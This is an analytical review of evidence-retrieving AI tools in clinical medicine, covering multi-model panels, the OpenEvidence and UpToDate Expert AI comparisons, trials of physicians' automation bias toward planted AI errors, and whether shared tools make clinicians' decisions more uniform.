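*MedCoAct* (2025) has a "doctor" agent and a "pharmacist" agent search separately, and the two retrieved largely different documents. But the doctor agent diagnoses and the pharmacist agent chooses drugs, so they never vote on the same question.

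Riccio and colleagues tested panels of specialists, all played by copies of one model, on 862 questions that most models get wrong. A separate critic identified a gap in the panel's reasoning, and the system then searched for evidence on that gap. This raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 20.3% to 26.3%. When the panel also recruited new specialists who read the same evidence, accuracy fell to 23.0%. Riccio and colleagues suggest that the evidence and the recruits were redundant or produced correlated errors, and they designed a variant that withholds the evidence from the recruits. The recruits in that variant have no evidence of their own, so the design does not test the effect of separate searches.

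In *SEMA-RAG* (2026), a system that sent one query per round scored 86.7% on licensing-examination questions, compared with 89.0% for two different queries and 90.0% for three. The gains shrank because additional queries tended to return overlapping or unhelpful results. Rosales and Miret (2025), in *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?*, found that a vote over one model's answers to differently worded versions of a question did better than a vote over different models' answers. Rewording a question would also change what a search returns, so it may be an easy way to vary the evidence.

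However, different documents are not always independent, because several papers may report the same trial. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that models give such papers too much weight as separate evidence. Two models could agree based on different papers that describe the same group of patients.

### An experiment that would settle it

A direct test could use nine different models and new questions with a clinician-checked answer key. For each question, the researchers would run the search nine times with different wording to produce nine reports. Each model would answer once with each report, giving 81 answers per question. Each model would also answer twice with no evidence, to show how much answers change by chance.

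The researchers would then group the same 81 answers in two ways. Each shared-evidence panel would contain the nine models' answers based on one report. Each separate-evidence panel would contain nine answers based on nine different reports, rotated so that every answer is used once. The models' average individual accuracy would therefore be the same in both groupings. If the majority is right more often with separate reports, or if two models that are both wrong choose the same option less often, the only possible cause is that the models no longer share a report.

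If wrong answers matched just as often with separate reports as with a shared one, the shared errors would have to come from the questions, the source or the models' training, and varied searches would not help. On 169 questions, the test would need about 13,700 answers with evidence, not many more than the 11,492 that Farajiamiri and colleagues collected in total. But it would need more than 169 questions, because the majority of their panel was wrong on only 20 when the models had reports.

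One objection to giving each model in a panel a different source is that some of the evidence will be worse, as it was when Kim and colleagues limited the search to a single type of source. Every model in the panel could then perform worse.

The earlier made-up example, in which models are right 85% of the time with a sound report and 20% with a misleading one, roughly shows how much worse the evidence could be before varying the sources stopped helping. The table assumes that separate searches go wrong independently.

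| Evidence | Each model right | Majority of 3 right | Majority of 9 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared report, 5% misleading | 81.75% | 89.7% | 94.6% |
| Separate reports, 5% misleading | 81.75% | 91.2% | 98.7% |
| Separate reports, 15% misleading | 75.25% | 84.7% | 95.3% |

With nine models, separate reports still do slightly better when three times as many of them are misleading. With three models, the advantage disappears when the misleading share rises from 5% to about 7.5%. A doctor who sees only one model's answer loses 6.5 points in the last row of the table, however much the panel gains.

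Real searches would also fail together more often than assumed in the table, because no query can find an answer that the source doesn't contain. For a small panel, it is probably safer to vary the wording of searches within good sources and leave out weaker ones.

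## Evidence-based AI tools in clinical use

Clinicians usually use retrieval through a finished product. In the United States, the most prominent are OpenEvidence, which answers typed questions from the medical literature with references, and UpToDate Expert AI, an assistant built on the UpToDate reference work. AusDoc's *‘Irredeemable flaws’* describes both as drawing only on clinical sources. Some hospitals connect such a tool to their records. According to HIT Consultant (2026), Cedars-Sinai, a health system in Los Angeles, has given its whole care team a version of OpenEvidence that relates the literature to a patient's other illnesses, medicines and test results.

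Each product combines a model, a search method and a library. Laboratory researchers can change one of these and hold the others fixed, but outsiders who test a product can usually judge only the combination.

### What clinicians ask

The first large study of how clinicians use an evidence-based AI tool appeared in *JAMA* on October 15, 2026. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that about 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners sent OpenEvidence about 270 million questions between January 2024 and June 2026. Monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) gives more exact counts of 952,008 clinicians and about 271 million questions, which works out to roughly 285 questions per clinician.

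Jeannot (2026), in *OpenEvidence*, points out that three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence and that the JAMA Network licenses content to the company. These ties are a minor concern for a count of users and questions, but they would be a serious one if the study had measured accuracy or patients' health.

Physicians asked about treatment in 33.1% of their questions and about diagnosis in 13.9%. Most published evaluations test diagnosis or examination questions, so, as Jeannot observes, the reliability of these tools for choosing a treatment or a dose is largely unknown. The German guideline tests are closer to this use than the radiology questions, but their questions were mainly about what a document recommends. A doctor choosing a treatment also has to decide whether the recommendation fits the patient.

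Nonalgorithmic reports that 35% to 88% of clinicians' questions, depending on the specialty, were about fields other than their own. Emergency medicine had the highest share, partly because emergency doctors treat every kind of illness. Still, a doctor is less likely to notice a wrong answer about an unfamiliar disease. Nonalgorithmic also reports that physicians within ten years of graduation made up 2.54 times as large a share of users as of the workforce. For residents and fellows, the ratio was 1.84.

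The editorial that accompanied the study warned that a tool may misinterpret a reference it cites and that the reference may not apply to the patient. The audit by Kim and colleagues supports the first point, since more than half of the passages their models cited were irrelevant.

### General models against specialised tools

In June 2026, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone Health published a comparison in *Nature Medicine* of OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI with three general models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes the study's design and the dispute that followed.

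The study used three sets of questions. The first was 500 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, which are in the style of the US medical licensing examination. The second was 500 clinical scenarios from HealthBench, which OpenAI had published, with a panel of three AI models judging the answers. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* gives these scores:

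| Tool | MedQA | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | between 89.6% and 97.4% | 88.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | between 89.6% and 97.4% | 77.0% |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6% |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3% |

On MedQA, Gemini got 13 questions wrong, OpenEvidence 52 and UpToDate Expert AI 58.

Peer reviewers objected that the general models had probably seen the benchmark answers in training. The researchers then added a third set, 100 questions based on real queries from physicians. Three physicians from a panel of 12 rated each response for correctness, clarity, completeness and safety, without knowing which tool had written it. The general models again scored higher.

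OpenEvidence asked the journal to retract the paper, alleging "a massive undisclosed conflict of interest and irredeemable methodological flaws". It said the researchers had asked for access to its software for a competing in-house product and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Oermann replied that the team had disclosed its relevant interests and stood by the results. UpToDate criticised the small sample and the lack of a rigorous reference standard. The researchers had published their rating rubric and some sample questions, but not the full set of 100.

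Some of these objections are reasonable. HealthBench is the weakest of the three tests, because OpenAI's model came first on OpenAI's benchmark and because AI judges can prefer different answers from human experts, as they did in the study of contrast-dye advice. The MedQA questions have been public for years. The 100 real queries are the best evidence, and two outside experts interviewed by Spichak, Adam Rodman and Marzyeh Ghassemi, found them the most compelling part. Ghassemi added that such ratings favour general models because those models write more fluently. Blinding may also have failed, as it did in the oral-cancer study, where surgeons could almost always tell which answers had used the guideline.

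A later preprint contradicted the *Nature Medicine* study, finding that OpenEvidence outperformed general models. None of the preprint's authors work for OpenEvidence, but the company helped develop and carry out the data collection and paid the physicians who rated the answers. Neither side regards the other's study as independent. The *Nature Medicine* result is more credible because the company had no part in it, although it comes from only 100 real questions.

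Neither study isolates the effect of retrieval. The specialised tools may differ from the general ones in the underlying model, its instructions, the length and layout of its answers, and the library it searches. General models can also search the web if the user allows it. In Kim and colleagues' tests, ordinary retrieval lowered GPT-5.4's score by 2.6 percentage points on sets of medical questions, while OpenEvidence scored 7.8 points below Gemini on MedQA. If retrieval lowers scores by about the same amount in both settings, most of the gap between OpenEvidence and Gemini would have to come from a weaker underlying model or some other part of the product. Measuring the effect of retrieval properly would mean running one model on the same questions with and without the licensed library, which would require the company's cooperation.

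The products have also changed since the study. Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, reports the company's claim that its Darwin model scored 100% on MedQA. Three months earlier, OpenEvidence had criticised the use of MedQA because of contamination, and the same doubt applies to its own score. In July the company launched EvidenceGrade, which shows how certain the evidence behind an answer is. Pennic (2026), in *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI*, reports the company's statement that the feature adapts GRADE, the method behind World Health Organization guidelines, and extends it to questions that no expert panel has appraised. Those questions have no published grades, so the feature's value depends on how closely its grades match those experts would give.

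Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence Errs on the Safe Side*, gave OpenEvidence 60 short cases and asked how urgently each patient needed care. When it erred, it tended to overestimate urgency. On the same benchmark, the consumer service ChatGPT Health had rated 51.6% of true emergencies as less urgent than they were. Overestimating urgency is safer than underestimating it in an emergency, but it can also fill emergency departments with people who don't need them.

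Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a Boston research centre, told Spichak that he looks up simple facts such as drug doses in OpenEvidence but uses a general model for tricky cases. This fits the laboratory results, in which retrieval helped most when a question depended on a specific fact in a specific document.

### When the advice is wrong

A clinical tool's effect on patients depends partly on whether clinicians notice its errors. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested this in a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Forty-four physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

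*When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one planted error in the case of a 55-year-old woman with drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing, weakness that worsened through the day, and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable nerve and muscle disease. The AI suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which is fatal, and cited a muscle test that did not appear in the case.

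Physicians given error-free advice ranked the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those given flawed advice. The second figure includes three cases in which the advice was sound. If the second group did as well as the first on those three, it was right in only about 62% of the cases with planted errors. NEJM Clinician notes that only about 70% of participants consulted the AI at all, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show how either kind of advice compares with none.

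The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment with mammograms that found a much larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Readers | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
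|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The product was invented for the study, and users might stop trusting a real tool that was wrong on 12 of 40 cases. But the pattern by experience is worrying because recent graduates use OpenEvidence most. The pattern also appears in a study of rare blood diseases, *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, in which a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. Biased suggestions removed much of that improvement. The people who benefit most from a tool therefore seem least able to catch its mistakes.

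Showing clinicians why a system reached its conclusion may not solve this. Bihorac cites a 2023 trial by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues with 457 US clinicians, whose diagnostic accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw systematically biased predictions. Marking the parts of the chest X-ray that the system had used helped little. References may work better because clinicians can check them, but they only help clinicians who open the source. Even those clinicians can be misled. The radiologist who read the RaR reports improved overall, but on one question gave up a diagnosis that was probably right.

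Clinicians do not follow advice blindly, however. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 228 US critical care physicians. The system compares a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with similar past patients, rather than searching medical text. It estimates the risk of death under 12 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure, and recommends the one with the lowest risk. The researchers deliberately used complex cases, on which the system did poorly. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment in advance.

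| Physicians' situation | Optimal choices |
|---|---|
| No AI advice | 47.1% |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% |
| If they had always followed the one recommendation | 31.8% |

The physicians who saw one recommendation did far better than the recommendation itself. When it was poor, many chose a neighbouring treatment, such as one with slightly more or less fluid, and those choices were often optimal. Some said that the advice had made them think again about the patient. But the share of physicians choosing exactly what the system recommended rose by about the same amount whether the advice was good or poor, which suggests that they could not reliably tell the two apart. The list of options to avoid also did harm when it wrongly included good treatments, reducing the share of physicians who chose them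 from 15.5% to 4.1%.

Labelling advice as coming from an AI does not seem to make doctors much more suspicious of it. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty rated AI-written consultation advice as highly as a specialist's. They adopted its recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they believed it came from an AI or a specialist. Equal trust is reasonable if the advice is equally good, and some evidence from practice favours AI advice. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), physicians who reviewed real visits found 12.7% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the AI Consult tool. Two language models that rated the same care found larger reductions of 19% and 21.5%, another case of AI judges giving more favourable ratings than human judges.

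Warnings can help clinicians decide when to check an AI recommendation more closely. A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of them with planted errors. Some physicians also saw the chatbot's general benchmark accuracy and a red, amber or green light for each case, and they scored significantly higher. The light averaged the ratings of three models from different families, so the trial also tested using other models as a check. It probably overstates how well this works, because the researchers planted the errors in one model's output and there was no reason for the other three to make the same errors. If all the models had read the same faulty passage, the light could have been green.

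### Do clinicians' decisions become more alike?

No published study appears to have measured whether clinicians who use the same evidence tool make more similar decisions than clinicians who don't, so the evidence on this is indirect. The *JAMA* study counted questions, and the trials of wrong advice scored each doctor against an answer key.

In the sepsis experiment, physicians without advice collectively chose an average of 7.7 different treatments for each case. When the system showed one recommendation, the share of physicians choosing it rose from 8.0% to 26.8%. If the six cases were alike and two physicians decided independently, the chance of both choosing that plan would have risen from under 1% to about 7%.

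The advice made the system's plan much more popular, equally so when the advice was poor, but it did not clearly increase overall agreement among physicians. Those who switched to the system's plan also left other plans on which they might have agreed. If the remaining physicians were spread across the other plans as before, overall agreement would have risen only if two physicians who both rejected the system's plan would have chosen the same plan less than about one time in five. With 7.7 treatments in use per case, the true rate could be above or below that.

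Advice from a language model might have a stronger effect, because models vary less than doctors do. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) tested 12 models ten times on each case. On the typical case, 11 of them made the same decision all ten times, while physicians split about 72 to 28. *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' and physicians' ratings of preventive care for two patients, each in a long and a short visit. The standard deviation of the models' ratings was 40% to 52% of the physicians'. If doctors all deferred to one such model, most of their disagreement would disappear.

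In *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025) presented OpenEvidence and five general models with four hospital decisions that had no single correct answer, such as whether to give a transfusion at a borderline blood count. They tested each tool in five separate sessions. Recommendations varied between tools and between sessions with the same tool. Two doctors could therefore consult the same tool about the same patient and get different advice, each with references.

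Clinicians also influence the tool. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) found that models' lists of diagnoses and next steps generally moved closer to a clinician's own when the prompt included the clinician's reasoning. Doctors who begin with different ideas would therefore tend to get different answers, which works against convergence. The tool also becomes a poorer check, because a doctor who enters a suspected diagnosis and gets it back may mistake this for independent support. Similarly, a search based on a model's first guess can return passages that favour that guess.

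*Effect of AI-driven simulation integrated with virtual case-based training* measured uniformity among clinicians directly, but it tested training, not a tool for use with patients. Two groups of 50 junior ophthalmologists trained for 12 weeks, one with AI-driven simulation and one without. Their median agreement with an expert consensus was 0.93 with the simulation and 0.52 without it, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers call this homogenisation and treat it as the aim. Because they measured agreement with a standard set by experts, their figure is closer to the share correct than to the majority share, and it does not show whether the trainees' remaining errors became more alike.

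### Shared practice and shared mistakes

Hospitals often want uniform care. Cedars-Sinai plans to add its own care pathways and protocols to OpenEvidence to make its care more consistent. In the sepsis experiment, unaided physicians chose many different treatments for the same patient and were right less than half the time, so much of the variation was error. When a tool leads more doctors to follow a sound guideline, their decisions become more alike because more of them are right.

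The same mechanism spreads a mistake if the guideline is out of date or the tool misreads it. At the scale of the *JAMA* study, an error that affected one answer in 100,000 would have appeared about 2,700 times. Each patient would get the wrong treatment, and colleagues who had received the same advice would be less likely to question it.

The editors of a shared source can correct an error once for everybody, which is impossible with 2,700 separate misunderstandings. But someone has to notice the error first, and disagreement between doctors is one way that happens. Before AI, many doctors already read the same guidelines and reference works, including UpToDate itself. The AI tool now also applies the source to a particular case and writes the conclusion, which leaves less room for two readers to interpret the same page differently.

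Reliance on the same tool may matter most for second opinions. An emergency doctor might ask the tool about a heart patient instead of phoning the cardiologist on call. If she later phones and the cardiologist has consulted the same tool, his agreement adds less than it would have without the tool. He still has his own training, and in the study of rare blood diseases, specialists benefited less from a model's suggestions, perhaps because they rely on them less. Studies would need to measure how independent his opinion remains.

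Some disagreement reflects how doctors weigh competing values rather than good practice or error. Physicians split 72 to 28 on cases that tested this, and some of those cases may have no right answer. A tool that always gives the same recommendation in such cases may give less weight to the patient's own priorities, even if it makes no factual mistake.

An experiment could separate these effects by giving the same cases to clinicians with one shared tool, with different tools and with none, and including some cases for which the shared source is wrong. The researchers would then count how often two clinicians chose the same right answer and how often they chose the same wrong one. Montefiore Medical Center in New York has registered a trial with part of this design. It randomly assigns internal medicine residents and attending physicians to use OpenEvidence or ChatGPT on cases from real patients,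 and blinded scorers rate the answers. It has no group without AI, so it cannot show whether either tool makes doctors' answers more alike. If the researchers publish the individual decisions, others could at least check whether two doctors with the same tool share more wrong answers than two doctors with different tools.
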